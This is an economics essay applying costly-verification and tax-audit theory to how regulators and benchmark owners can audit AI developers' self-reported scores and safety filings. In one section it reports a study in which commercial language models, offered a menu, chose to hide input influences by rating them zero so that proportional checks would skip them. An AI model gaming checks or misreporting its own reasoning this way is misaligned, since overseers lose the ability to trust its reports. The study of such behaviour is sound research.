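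Border and Sobel assume that nobody can pay more than they own, and an AI start-up with little money has little to lose. If it would gain 1 by misreporting and lose 0.5 if caught, the evaluator would need to audit two-thirds of its reports. For a large developer, a fixed maximum fine may be small compared with the revenue from a successful launch. If the fine F is still 3 but the gain G is 10, the threshold is 77%. Legislators can avoid this by tying the penalty to the gain. Das and colleagues cite China's fines for unlicensed exports, which are five to ten times the illicit turnover. If the turnover is the exporter's gain, the threshold is between 10% and 20% whatever the size of the shipment.

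Sometimes the evaluator can't impose a fine. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2020) studies decisions in which no money changes hands, such as the European Commission's choice to approve or block a merger. In these decisions, the worst penalty for lying is refusal. Suppose a regulator approves 40% of AI models whose developers honestly report a worrying result, approves every model with a reassuring report, and refuses any developer it catches lying. If it audits a reassuring report with probability p, a developer with a worrying result gets approval 40% of the time by being honest and (1 − p) of the time by lying, so p must be at least 60% to keep lying from improving its chances. If the regulator never approved developers who honestly reported a worrying result, they would lose nothing by lying, and the regulator would have to audit every reassuring report.

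Erlanson and Kleiner find that the decision-maker should treat the people with the worst prospects somewhat more generously than their cases merit. This makes honesty more attractive to them, so fewer checks are needed on everyone else. A safety regulator might reasonably reject this advice, since it would have to approve more of the dangerous models in order to run fewer audits.

Border and Sobel's rebate is another way to cope with a limited penalty. A benchmark owner that certifies scores could charge developers 0.4 for each high score they submit, but waive the fee and pay them 2 if the score passes an audit. The fee reduces the value of a successful lie to 0.6. If a developer caught lying still loses 3 in total, the threshold falls from 25% to 0.6/3.6, or one in six. At that audit rate, an honest developer with a high score pays 0.4 five times out of six and receives 2 the sixth time,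 so it breaks even on average. Border and Sobel show that without a cap on the reward, a collector would always do better by promising a larger reward with a smaller probability, but at some point nobody would believe the promise.

### Which reports to check

The evaluator only needs to audit the reports that a liar would want to send. Suppose 20 developers submit scores for a public ranking, and eight of them claim results high enough to attract customers. A developer gains nothing by inflating a score that is still too low to attract customers, so the evaluator can ignore the other 12. Giving each of the eight a one-in-four chance of an audit takes two audits on average, compared with five if all 20 face the same chance, and deters lying equally well.

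Developers are tempted to report low scores in safety filings, so a regulator should concentrate its audits on models reported to fall short of a dangerous capability, much as Townsend's lender checks borrowers who claim to have earned little. A leaderboard owner should concentrate on high scores, since those are the ones developers are tempted to inflate. An evaluator that receives both kinds of report needs a different audit rule for each.

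When reports can take many values, the audit rate should rise with the reward. If an undeserved middling score is worth 0.5 to a developer, an undeserved top score is worth 1, and F is 3 for both, the thresholds are 14% and 25%. Das and colleagues use a general version of this calculation. Their audit rates make all the tempting lies about equally unprofitable and leave the least rewarding reports unaudited. The developer with the weakest model gains most from a top score, so a rate that deters it will also deter developers with better models if they face the same penalty.

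Erlanson and Kleiner add the practical rule that an evaluator should verify only the claims that would change its decision. If a regulator would allow a release because of the developer's safeguards even if the model were highly capable, it doesn't need to audit the capability score. Following the rule takes some discipline, because a surprising score on a famous benchmark is more interesting to check than an unremarkable one that determines whether a safety duty applies.

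### Where AI evaluation differs from lending

Townsend's lender can change the terms of the loan to make honesty more attractive. An AI evaluator usually can't do this, because customers decide what a high score is worth. Regulators have somewhat more influence over the gain from lying, because they can set the scores at which duties begin. If every duty begins at a single score, a developer just above that score gains a great deal by reporting one point less. Duties that increase in steps would reduce the gain from a small lie, so fewer audits would be needed to prevent it.

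A project's return is also a single amount of money that a check reveals exactly, whereas measurements of capability can differ widely, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 did. An evaluator therefore has to specify the model version, harness and computing budget that an honest report must use before it can punish a false one. Otherwise, developers will choose favourable settings and no audit will find a lie. A report may also contain many scores. If a developer inflates one score out of ten and the evaluator re-runs only one, chosen at random, a 25% chance of an audit becomes a 2.5% chance of exposure, which is far below the threshold. Even an audit of the inflated score can miss the lie, so the evaluator has to audit more often to compensate.

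Unlike the borrower, who knows the return, a developer may not know how capable its own model is. If it stops testing early, it can understate a capability without knowingly saying anything false. Penalties for false statements won't deter this, but a penalty for inadequate testing might.

All these calculations also assume that the evaluator carries out the audits it promised. Border and Sobel point out that if the threat of audits makes everyone honest, the tax collector knows in advance what each audit will find, yet still has to pay for it and then give the honest taxpayer a rebate. An evaluator without a binding commitment would be tempted to skip the audits, and developers would soon expect it to.

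### Danish taxpayers and the threat of an audit

The threshold matters only if people respond to the chance of an audit. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports the best test of this, a field experiment with a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. In the first year, the tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both halves, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of an audit. Because audits and letters were assigned at random, later differences between the groups show the effect of enforcement.

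The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had already reported to the tax authority. On income that only the taxpayers reported, the evasion rate was 41.6%. Overall evasion was modest because third parties report most Danish income. The threshold predicts this difference, since anyone who hides a salary that the employer has reported is almost certain to be caught, whereas the authority may never learn of a cash payment unless it audits. The same people often have both kinds of income, so the general honesty of Danes can't explain the gap.

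People who had been audited reported more of their own income the next year, as did people who received a letter. Neither audits nor letters affected income reported by third parties, where there was little evasion to prevent. In the working-paper version of the study, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) added that letters had a larger effect when they announced a higher chance of an audit. They attribute the effect of past audits to learning, because people who are audited come to think detection is more likely. An evaluator can therefore influence developers both by auditing them and by announcing how likely audits are.

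Scores on public benchmarks resemble Danish salaries because outsiders can check them, while internal safety tests are more like cash income. If developers behave like taxpayers, evaluators should expect most false reports to involve internal tests and focus their audits there. They could also make some of these tests easier to verify by arranging for an outside laboratory to run them and send the results directly to the regulator, as employers report salaries to the tax authority.

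A few large companies may not behave like thousands of individual taxpayers, though. A developer can estimate its chances of exposure more carefully, and it has more to lose from a scandal. The Danish taxpayers also declared much of their self-reported income even though they might have got away with hiding it, so something other than the threat of an audit kept many of them honest. And the letters announced audit chances of 50% and 100%, well above the 25% in the running example. The results show that people respond to the threat of an audit, but not whether a developer would notice the difference between 20% and 30%.

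## Do audits deter better when they are chosen after the reports are in?

Under a report-contingent rule, a benchmark owner might promise, before any reports arrive, to audit one in four of the developers that claim a score above 90%. The owner learns whom to audit only from the reports, but each developer can work out its own risk of an audit before it writes one. Under an adaptive rule, that risk also depends on what the other developers report. For example, the owner might promise to audit one in four of these claims if ten or fewer developers make them, and all of them if more do. Audits are discretionary if the owner promises nothing, reads the reports and then picks the ones that look worth checking.

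The answer depends on which of the three practices is used, since all of them choose audits after the reports are in. A discretionary audit deters a developer only if the developer expects the evaluator to carry it out. When a rule binds the evaluator, targeting certain reports deters better than selecting developers at random from the whole list. Letting the audit rate depend on all developers' reports adds almost no deterrence when there are many developers, but can add a good deal when there are few.

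### Aiming at the reports a liar would send

Suppose 100 developers report to an evaluator that can run 20 audits. Half have strong models and half have weak ones. With the running example's gain of 1 and loss of 3, lying is worthwhile on average whenever the chance of an audit is below 25%. If the evaluator draws 20 names from all 100, every developer has a 20% chance of being audited, so all 50 weak developers have a reason to lie.

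Since no developer in this example would fake a low score, the evaluator can instead choose all 20 developers to audit from those that claim high scores. If only the 50 strong developers make that claim, the chance of an audit doubles to 40% with the same number of audits, and lying loses a developer 0.6 on average.

Laboratory experiments also suggest that audits deter better when they depend on what people report. Alm, Cronshaw and McKee (1993), in *Tax Compliance with Endogenous Audit Selection Rules*, found that tying the chance of an audit to what people declared produced far more compliance than random audits did, even when the random rate was 50%. The most effective rule was a cut-off, under which the authority audits people who declare less than a set amount. This rule required many audits, so some of the extra compliance may have come from auditing more rather than from choosing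 better whom to audit. Compliance also rose significantly when a person's current declaration affected audits of their past or future returns. Similarly, an evaluator could review a developer's earlier reports when a new one looks suspicious, so that getting caught would have more serious consequences. But people in a laboratory play for small sums, so the effects may not be the same size for companies.

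### Which developers lie, and what they claim

Das and colleagues worked out who lies under any audit rule that depends on the report. In their model, many applicants each privately know what they qualify for, and higher claims earn more. The evaluator announces an audit probability for each possible claim. The penalty for a false claim depends on the claim, not on what the applicant actually qualifies for, so a given false claim has the same expected value for everyone who makes it.

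For example, suppose low, middle and top scores earn a developer 1, 2 and 3, and a developer caught in any false claim loses 4. The evaluator audits 10% of middle claims and 30% of top claims. A false middle claim then earns 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.6 on average, and a false top claim earns 3 − 0.3 × 4 = 1.8. A developer whose true score is low would earn only 1 by being honest, so it claims the top score. A developer whose true score is middle reports it honestly, because the 2 it earns is more than any false claim would bring.

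Das and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Every developer below some level makes whichever false claim is worth most, and the rest report honestly. To stop the lying in the example, the evaluator has to audit more than half of the top claims. It also has to audit more than a quarter of the middle claims, because otherwise the weakest developers would switch to those. Auditing more middle claims alone wouldn't help, because no liar is making one.

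Enforcing complete honesty may not be worthwhile. In a simulation with three types of applicant, Das and colleagues found that when most applicants qualify for the top payment, the agency does best to let everyone claim it. A safety regulator would have to weigh this differently, because one falsely reassuring report about a dangerous model could do far more harm than an undeserved benefit payment.

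The best rule therefore depends on how many developers are weak, which an evaluator may not know. Das and colleagues show that an evaluator can slowly learn the best rule by trying different ones over many rounds of reporting. They prove a bound on the average shortfall per round that falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so cutting the bound to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds. This approach might suit an agency with weekly benefit claims better than an evaluator that hears from each developer a few times a year.

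### Judging a rule by its worst outcome

The same audit rule can allow more than one stable pattern of reporting. A pattern is stable if no applicant would gain by departing from it alone. In much of the earlier theory, the test is whether honest reporting is one of the stable patterns. Das and colleagues use a stricter test, scoring each rule on the assumption that applicants will settle on whichever stable pattern is worst for the evaluator.

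Their benefits example, in which half of the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for 2, shows how much this matters. Serving an applicant correctly is worth 3 to the agency for the lower type and 4 for the higher type, and giving the higher payment to a lower-type applicant is worth nothing. Let p be the chance that the agency audits a claim for the higher payment, at a cost of 1. If everyone is honest, the agency keeps 3 − 1 = 2 from each lower applicant and 4 − 2 − p from each higher one, for an average of

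(4 − p) / 2.

If every lower applicant lies, each of them brings the agency nothing, costs it 2, and returns a net 3 whenever it audits (the penalty of 4 less the cost of the audit). That comes to 3p − 2, and averaging it with the 2 − p from the higher applicants leaves just

p.

At the threshold audit rate of 1/4, both patterns are stable, so the agency might receive 1.875 or 0.25, and only the 0.25 counts under the worst-outcome test. The example therefore has no best audit rate, because for any rate above 1/4, a slightly lower rate still above 1/4 would bring the agency closer to 1.875.

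### What an adaptive rule adds

An adaptive rule allows much stronger threats. The agency in this example could announce that it will audit a quarter of the higher claims if exactly half of the applicants make one, as they would if everyone were honest, and audit every applicant otherwise. Mass lying then can't be stable, because every liar would be certain to be audited.

Even so, Das and colleagues prove that the best adaptive rule gets the agency no more than 15/8. When everyone else is honest, one applicant in a very large population can lie without visibly changing the share of higher claims, so the lie doesn't trigger extra audits. That applicant considers only the ordinary audit rate, which still has to be 1/4. The adaptive rule's only benefit is that the agency can audit at exactly 1/4 instead of slightly above it.

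One of the proof's two conditions is that penalties rise proportionally no faster than rewards as claims get higher. A flat fine or a fixed multiple of the reward satisfies this condition. So does the two-type example, where the reward doubles from 1 to 2 while the penalty rises only from 3 to 4. A regulator could easily break the condition by issuing a small fine for a modest exaggeration and banning a developer that falsely claims the top score. The evaluator might then prefer lying developers to spread over several false claims. In that case the equivalence no longer applies, and an adaptive rule could do better.

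The other condition is that each reporter is too small to affect the overall mix of reports. This assumption is reasonable for people claiming benefits but false for frontier AI, where a handful of companies build the most capable models. Das and colleagues leave open the case of a limited number of reporters.

### When one lie changes the count

Suppose there are eight developers, and the evaluator knows that exactly four have strong models but not which four. It promises to audit nobody if up to four developers claim high scores, and to audit all claimants if more than four do. If one or more weak developers lie, the count exceeds four and every liar is certain to be caught. The weak developers therefore stay honest and the evaluator performs no audits, whereas auditing claimants at a fixed rate of 25% would require one audit on average.

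Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) prove a general version of this in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*. They imagine a home exam in which students report their own scores and the teacher can re-test some of them. If the teacher knows exactly how many students deserve each score, she can find the highest score that more students report than deserve, and re-test everyone who reported it. The only stable outcome is then that everyone reports honestly and she re-tests nobody. Meir and colleagues call this a toy mechanism because a teacher is unlikely to know the exact numbers.

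The evaluator needs an accurate count of the strong developers. If it believes that five of the eight are strong when only four are, one weak developer can lie safely as long as no other does. If it believes that only three are strong, it has to audit four honest developers every time.

The evaluator can tolerate some uncertainty about the number of strong developers. Suppose it knows only that there are four or five. It can promise no audits if there are up to four high claims, a 26% chance of an audit for each claimant if there are five, and certain audits if there are six or more. If four developers are strong, a lone liar raises the number of high claims to five and faces a 26% chance of an audit, which is just enough to deter it. If five are strong, a lone liar raises the number to six and is sure to be audited. If everyone reports honestly, the evaluator performs no audits when four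 developers are strong and 1.3 on average when five are, compared with 1.04 and 1.3 under a fixed 26% rate. The advantage shrinks as the evaluator becomes less sure of the count. The scheme also assumes that no strong developer reports a low score by mistake, since a liar could then make a high claim without pushing the total above the number of strong developers.

Meir and colleagues' main mechanism avoids this weakness by making honesty the best choice whatever the others do. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the evaluator picks a cut-off γ. It records every report below γ as γ, without an audit. It audits a higher report t with probability

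(t − γ) / (t + ξ),

where ξ is the largest penalty it can impose beyond cancelling the score. With a cut-off of 0.6 and no extra penalty, it audits 25% of the developers that report 0.8 and 40% of those that report 1. Any lie then earns 0.6 on average, which a developer can get just by telling the truth. The price is that weak developers receive more credit than they deserve. On the distribution of scores in the SAT, the American university admissions test, Meir and colleagues calculate that auditing 20% of students would keep the average excess below 5% of the grade.

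To choose γ well, the evaluator has to know roughly how the true scores are distributed. It can estimate this from the reports if it sets each developer's cut-off using only the other developers' reports, so that no developer can improve its own treatment by lying. Meir and colleagues show that estimating the distribution this way adds at most 1/n to the average excess credit, where n is the number of reporters. With 100 developers that is at most one point on a 100-point scale, but with eight it could be as much as 12.5 points. So although a small group makes it easier to catch a liar by counting claims, it makes the distribution harder to estimate from those claims.

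### When false reports use up the budget

In the example with 100 developers, aiming 20 audits at the 50 high claims worked because the weak developers were honest. If they lie, there are more high claims, and the same 20 audits cover a smaller share of them.

| Weak developers that lie | High claims | Chance of an audit | Average profit from a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 40% | −0.60 |
| 10 | 60 | 33% | −0.33 |
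| 30 | 80 | 25% | 0 |
| 40 | 90 | 22% | 0.11 |
| 50 | 100 | 20% | 0.20 |

It is stable for all the weak developers to be honest, and also for all of them to lie. A weak developer does best by being honest if it expects the others to be honest, and by lying if it expects more than 30of them to lie. An evaluator could therefore run the same scheme for years without trouble, then face widespread lying after a rumour that everybody is cheating.

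An evaluator with only 20 audits can't rule out mass lying by choosing a better adaptive rule. When all 100 developers claim high scores, their reports are identical, and an evaluator that treats them alike can give each at most a 20% chance of an audit. Das and colleagues show that mass lying remains stable under every such rule until the budget exceeds the number of reporters multiplied by the threshold, here 100 × 0.25 = 25. With exactly 25 audits, a liar breaks even, so mass lying is still stable. A 26th audit makes the average lie lose 0.04 even if every developer lies, which eliminates that outcome.

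The evaluator needs the capacity for 26 audits but won't normally use all of it. If it promises to audit 26% of high claims, however many there are, developers will be honest and it will carry out 13 audits on average. It should promise a rate instead of a number, and keep enough money in reserve to audit at that rate even if it receives many more high claims than expected. A public institute with a fixed annual budget may find it hard to get funding for audits it doesn't expect to perform.

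Tax authorities have the same problem. Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon, in *Using Divide and Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, explain that random enforcement with limited capacity can deter individuals if most people comply, but is overstretched if most don't. They propose enforcing in a known order of priority. With the 100 developers, the evaluator would publish a ranking and work down it, giving each high claim a 26% chance of an audit until the expected number of audits reached 20, which is enough to cover 76 high claims. The first 76 developers know that they face a 26% chance even if everyone lies, so they report honestly. If half of them are strong, they make 38 high claims and use up about 10 audits. The other 10 audits are more than enough for the remaining 24 developers, so they have no reason to lie either.

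The ranking makes 20 audits sufficient because the evaluator no longer treats identical claims alike when capacity runs short. But the developers near the bottom have to trust that those above them have followed this reasoning. Chassang and colleagues claim that priorities guarantee high compliance only in settings without "behavioral frictions". A safer method is to proceed in stages, so that nobody has to guess. *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang, 2024) describes a trial of this method with 13,432 property taxpayers in a district of Lima. The district threatened one small group at a time, moving on as payments freed up its staff. Using a model of taxpayers' behaviour, the paper estimates that the method would raise 11.3% more revenue from the same number of collection actions. The estimate concerns the payment of property tax rather than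 the truth of a report, but an evaluator could similarly audit one batch of developers, publish the results and then turn to the next.

### Competing for a single prize

In Das and colleagues' model, what one applicant receives doesn't depend on what the others claim. But developers often compete for something only one of them can have, such as a government contract or first place on a leaderboard. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies this case and finds that the best rule depends on the whole set of reports.

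In a favoured-agent mechanism, the agency names one favoured developer and sets a threshold before the reports arrive. It then subtracts the cost of an audit from the value each developer claims. If no other developer's net claim exceeds the threshold, the favoured developer wins without an audit. Otherwise, the agency audits the developer with the highest net claim, which may be the favoured one, and awards it the contract if the claim is true. If a rival exaggerates enough to be selected, the audit therefore exposes the exaggeration and the rival loses. The favoured developer can win without an audit, but its own report doesn't affect whether that happens, so it gains nothing by lying.

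Suppose two developers compete for a contract, each model is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the agency, and an audit costs 8. The best rule is to give the contract to the favoured developer unless its rival claims more than 40, in which case the agency audits the higher claim. The agency then gets 60.8 on average after audit costs, compared with 58.7 if it always audits the higher claim and 50 if it awards the contract without asking for reports. The best rule saves money by skipping the audit when the rival is unlikely to be much better.

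A public agency might struggle to justify naming a favourite, even if the incumbent supplier often is one in practice. The rule also depends on audits always revealing the truth. The broader lesson is that when developers compete for one prize, auditors need to check only the claim that would win it.

### When audits discourage honest reports

The analysis so far leaves out the burden that audits place on honest developers. An audit takes up staff time, may delay a release and can produce a false alarm. If the evaluator mostly audits one kind of report, honest developers have a reason to avoid making that kind of report.

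Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, studied this effect in language models' explanations of their own answers, not in developers' scores. They asked a model to answer a question and then rate from 0 to 1 how much each part of the input had influenced the answer. To check a rating, they altered that part of the input three times and measured how often the answer changed. The model lost points for the squared gap between its rating and that frequency.

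Three trials give only a rough measurement, so even a truthful rating loses some points when someone checks it. If a part of the input changes the answer half the time, the expected loss from an honest rating of 0.5 is 0.5 × 0.5 / 3, or about 0.08. Zhang and colleagues considered a verifier that can't check every part, so it selects parts in proportion to the importance the model gives them. A part rated zero is then never checked, so its rating loses no points.

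In calculations covering 4,000 cases, when a factor's chance of being checked was proportional to its rating, a perfectly self-interested reporter rated 36.9% of the factors at zero to avoid scrutiny. When every factor had the same fixed chance of a check, the reporter rated them all truthfully. Choosing 10% of the checks without regard to the ratings, and the rest proportionally, restored truthful reporting in about 98% of cases without adding checks.

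The evidence from real models is weaker. Zhang and colleagues gave five commercial models a menu of possible reports. When the menu listed each option's expected reward, the models overwhelmingly chose to hide their influences under proportional checking and to report them truthfully under fixed checking, but this mostly shows that they could pick the largest number. They adapted much less when they had only a description of the rule. Developers employ people who can calculate the expected rewards, so developers may respond more like the self-interested reporter than like the models.

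For AI evaluators the danger is greatest in safety filings. If a regulator audits only the models whose developers report dangerous capabilities, which are the ones it will naturally want to examine more closely, it punishes candour and leaves the falsely reassuring reports unchecked. As in the running example, audits belong on the reports a liar would want to send, but an evaluator can misjudge which reports those are. Reserving only two of its 20 audits for developers drawn at random from the whole list helps guard against that mistake. The problem matters less on a leaderboard, because few developers would give up the customers a high score attracts just to avoid an audit.

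### Choosing targets with other data

An evaluator usually knows more about a developer than the developer's reported score. It might know how much computing power went into the model or how an earlier version performed, and it could use this to decide what to audit. But much of this information also comes from the developer.

Hämäläinen, Ferraz and Castillo Ramos (2026), in *Optimal Hybrid Tax Enforcement*, analyse the problem for company taxes. A firm reports both its profit and its class of activity, and the tax authority commits to auditing profits below a cut-off in each class. Suppose the cut-off is lower for research than for ordinary business. An ordinary firm can then escape an audit by calling its activity research and lowering its reported profit to just above the research cut-off. To stop this, the authority has to check every report below the higher cut-off, either by auditing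 the firm's profit, which is expensive, or by comparing the claimed class with information from third parties, which is cheaper. If it accepts the claimed classes without checking them, it can do worse than if it ignored them.

A safety regulator could make the same mistake. Suppose 20 developers report that their models lack a dangerous capability, and ten of them add that they used too little computing power to produce it. Auditing a quarter of all 20 reports would take five audits on average. Skipping the ten low-compute reports would reduce that to 2.5, but then any developer with a dangerous model would also claim to have used little computing power. A better plan is to audit a quarter of the other ten reports and check a quarter of the low-compute claims against cloud providers' bills, with a full audit for any mismatch. If a check costs a tenth as much as an audit, this plan costs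 as much as 2.75 audits. It assumes that small models really can't have the capability and that developers can't hide their computing bills.

Evaluators don't need such checks when they use information that developers can't alter. If a developer reports that its model is weak at hacking, but the released model does very well on an outsider's programming test, the regulator has good reason to audit the developer, whatever it wrote elsewhere in the filing. A model that the company uses only internally has no such outside score.

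## What happens when the evaluator has not bound itself to audit?

If no rule binds an evaluator to audit, it can still announce audits. But if the announcement made every developer report honestly, the evaluator would have no reason to carry them out. Developers can foresee this, so they ignore the announcement, and the weak ones claim high scores.

Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986), in *The Tax Compliance Game*, called such announcements "empty threats" and modeled what happens without them. Earlier economists had mostly taken the chance of a tax audit as given and studied only the taxpayer. In this model, taxpayers report a high or low income, and the tax agency then audits whenever it expects to gain more than the audit costs. Complete honesty can't last, because the agency would have no reason to audit and taxpayers could then cheat safely. Universal cheating usually can't last either,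 since audits would become profitable and deter some of it. The stable outcome is therefore usually a mix of some cheating and some audits.

### How many developers lie, and how often the evaluator audits

The same reasoning applies to developers' scores. Let q be the share of developers with weak models, c the cost of an audit, and H the evaluator's benefit from catching a false claim. Developers with strong models honestly report high scores. If a share x of the weak developers also claim high scores, the chance that any given high claim is false is

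qx / (qx + 1 − q).

An audit is worthwhile if this chance multiplied by H exceeds c. If it falls short, the evaluator audits nobody, and every weak developer wants to lie. If it exceeds c, the evaluator audits every high claim, and no weak developer wants to lie. In equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone, the expected benefit of an audit must therefore equal its cost:

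qxH = c(qx + 1 − q), which gives x = c(1 − q) / (q(H − c)).

The evaluator then neither gains nor loses by auditing, so it is willing to audit any share of the high claims. Some weak developers lie while others stay honest only if that share equals the deterrence threshold, G/(G + F).

In the running example, a developer gains 1 if a lie succeeds and loses 3 if it is exposed. Suppose that half of the developers are weak, an audit costs the evaluator 1, and catching a false claim is worth 10 to the evaluator. (Only the ratio of the last two numbers matters, so they can be in any unit.) Then 1 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 9), or 11%, of weak developers overstate their scores, and the evaluator audits 25% of high claims.

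With 100 developers, this means 50 true high claims and on average 5.6 false ones. The evaluator carries out 13.9 audits and catches 1.4 false claims. Catching them is worth 13.9 to the evaluator, which just offsets the burden of the audits. An evaluator bound to audit 26% of high claims, just above the threshold, would carry out 13 audits and face no false claims. Being free to skip audits therefore does not reduce the number of audits here, and it leaves the evaluator facing false claims.

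These equilibrium percentages are better read as the levels around which lying and auditing would tend to settle, since real evaluators and developers won't calculate them. An evaluator that finds few false claims for a while may cut back its audits, see more lies the next year and start auditing again.

### Why a larger penalty doesn't reduce lying

If a regulator raises the penalty for exposure, F, from 3 to 9, a 10% chance of an audit is enough to deter a weak developer from lying. The evaluator responds by auditing 10% of high claims instead of 25%, but the share of weak developers that lie, x, stays at 11%. F doesn't affect x because the evaluator compares only its own benefit from an audit with its own cost. Whatever the penalty, it won't audit unless at least 10% of high claims are false.

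The table shows what happens to 100 developers when one number changes and the others stay as they were.

| Change | Weak developers that lie | Chance of an audit | Number of audits | False claims not caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 25% | 13.9 | 4.2 |
| Loss if caught (F) rises from 3 to 9 | 11% | 10% | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Gain from a lie (G) rises from 1 to 3 | 11% | 50% | 27.8 | 2.8 |
| Cost of an audit (c) rises from 1 to 2 | 25% | 25% | 15.6 | 9.4 |
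| Benefit of a catch (H) rises from 10 to 20 | 5% | 25% | 13.2 | 2.0 |

The harsher penalty lets more false claims through, since the same number of developers lie and the evaluator checks fewer of them. Surprisingly, the total number of audits goes up when audits become more expensive, as Graetz and colleagues also found for taxes. Lying has to become more common before an expensive audit is worth its cost. The extra false claims add to the reports subject to audit, and the evaluator still audits 25% of those reports.

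Penalties do reduce lying if the evaluator benefits from them. In the main version of the tax model, the agency counts fines as revenue, so a higher fine makes a catch more valuable and leads to both less cheating and fewer audits. If fines raised H from 10 to 16 in the running example, the share of weak developers that lie would fall from 11% to 7%. But when Graetz and colleagues assumed that the agency cares only about how much hidden income it uncovers, the fine no longer affected cheating. A regulator whose fines go to the national treasury is probably closer to this second case. Legislators who raise the fine for false reports may then only lower the regulator's costs. In a working paper for the US Treasury, McCubbin concluded from such models that tax policymakers and enforcers may need to coordinate closely.

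Graetz and colleagues' model includes taxpayers who report truthfully whatever the incentives. Developers like this would reduce the number of false claims only if fewer than one in nine weak developers were willing to lie. If half were willing, each of them would lie with a probability of 22% instead of 11%, and the evaluator would receive just as many false claims as if all were willing. When fewer than one in nine are willing, the evaluator stops auditing and all of the willing developers lie.

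### When the evaluator never audits

The share of high claims that are false is highest when every weak developer lies, and it then equals q. If qH is less than c, audits are never worthwhile, so the evaluator doesn't audit and every weak developer lies. In the running example, this happens when fewer than 10% of developers are weak. If eight of the 100 developers are weak and all eight claim high scores, an audit has an expected benefit of 0.8 and costs 1.

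This is a serious problem for safety filings, where developers are tempted to understate dangerous capabilities. If only 5% of models have a dangerous capability, the regulator won't audit reassuring reports unless catching a false one is worth more than 20 times the cost of an audit. It may well be worth that much to the public. But the regulator pays for the audit, so its decision depends on H, its own benefit from catching a false report. H may be low if the regulator gets little credit for doing so.

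A small budget can also lead every weak developer to lie. Suppose the evaluator in the running example can afford only 13 audits. If it were bound to audit 26% of high claims, 13 audits would be enough as long as developers expected one another to be honest. Without a binding rule, it starts auditing only when 11% of weak developers lie, which brings the number of high claims to 55.6. Thirteen audits cover 23% of those claims. This is below the threshold for deterring lies, so more developers lie and coverage falls further. The only equilibrium is for all 50 weak developers to claim high scores.

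Graetz and colleagues found the same collapse in their model but warned that it depends largely on having only two possible reports. When income can take any value in a range, people can cheat a little more or a little less, so a tight audit budget increases cheating gradually. They also pointed out that a tax agency can move money into audits from its other work. A large regulator could do the same, but a small benchmark owner might have no other work to take money from.

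### What changes when the parties can adjust the contract

In the tax model, the stakes are fixed before the game begins, but Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, let the auditing side choose them. In his model, a principal, such as a buyer, contracts with an agent, such as a supplier, who alone knows the cost of production. The principal can't commit to an audit, so the contract has to give the agent a reason to comply and the principal a reason to check. The principal audits with a higher probability than one who can commit, and asks for more output from a high-cost agent than it would if everyone could see the costs. Khalil (1991), in *Essays on Information Gathering in Principal-Agent Contracts*, the dissertation where he first developed the model, found that even a well-designed contract can't induce truthful reports with certainty.

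The same thing happens with loans, for which economists first developed costly state verification. According to *Project Financing when the Principal Cannot Commit*, an entrepreneur whose financier can't commit to checking the project's return does best to misreport it some of the time. *Contracting under Ex Post Moral Hazard and Non-Commitment* reaches a similar conclusion for insurance claimants who can misstate the size of a loss but can't fake an accident. The best insurance policy pays more than the loss on large claims and, on average, less than the loss on small ones, which gives the insurer more to save by exposing a false large claim.

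### What commitment does, and when evidence can replace it

Erlanson and Kleiner study approval decisions in which the worst penalty is refusal, and they assume that the decision-maker fixes the rule in advance. Under the best rule in their model, everyone is honest, but the decision-maker still checks every claim that changes the outcome. Because each check only confirms what the decision-maker already knows, it would always prefer to skip the check once the claims are in.

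The evaluator has to commit to its approval decisions as well as its audits. In the earlier example, the regulator approves 40% of the models whose developers honestly report a worrying result, so it needs to audit only 60% of the reassuring reports. But once a developer has reported a worrying result, the regulator would rather refuse the model. If it is free to refuse, developers will expect it to, and the regulator will again have to audit every reassuring report. Promising leniency may be harder for a safety regulator than promising audits, since it would have to explain publicly why it approved a model that it knew to be worrying.

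Commitment matters less when developers can prove their claims. Suppose an outside laboratory runs a test and gives the developer a signed record of every attempt. A developer with a poor record can withhold it but can't forge a better one. The evaluator will suspect that a developer who shows no record is hiding a poor one, and it can act on that suspicion without a binding rule. Erlanson and Kleiner cite a 2019 result by Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman that commitment is not an issue in a class of models with evidence like this, but they add that the result doesn't extend to costly verification, where the evaluator must spend resources to learn the truth. A developer's internal test logs fall between the two cases, because an outsider may have to pay someone to find out whether the developer has edited them.

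### Ways to make the promise believable

A legislature could write the audit rate into law. If the law required the regulator to audit 26% of high claims, anyone could check compliance by counting the claims and the audits. But a quota doesn't ensure that the audits are thorough, and a regulator that expects to find nothing has a reason to spend as little as possible on each one. If hasty audits miss half of the false claims, a developer that lies has only a 13% chance of being caught at a 26% audit rate, and lying is again worth the risk. A quota that deters lying may also look wasteful, since the regulator will report 13 audits and no violations every year.

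Public random draws solve a different problem. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an evaluator has kept a promise to audit at random. If it promises to audit each of eight high claims with 25% probability, there is a 10% chance that it will audit none of them even if it keeps its promise. An evaluator that skipped its audits could therefore blame luck. To remove that excuse, it could draw lots in public after the reports arrive and publish the result of each audit.

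Random audits can be useful even when everyone is honest. Graetz and colleagues describe a programme in which the US tax authority examined the returns of randomly chosen taxpayers line by line, mainly to learn what careful audits could find and so choose its other targets better. An AI evaluator could similarly use random audits to learn how much scores vary between harnesses. In the running example, if that knowledge is worth half the cost of each audit, the share of weak developers that lie falls from 11% to 5%, because fewer false claims are needed to make auditing worthwhile. If it is worth the full cost, auditing is worthwhile even if no developer lies.

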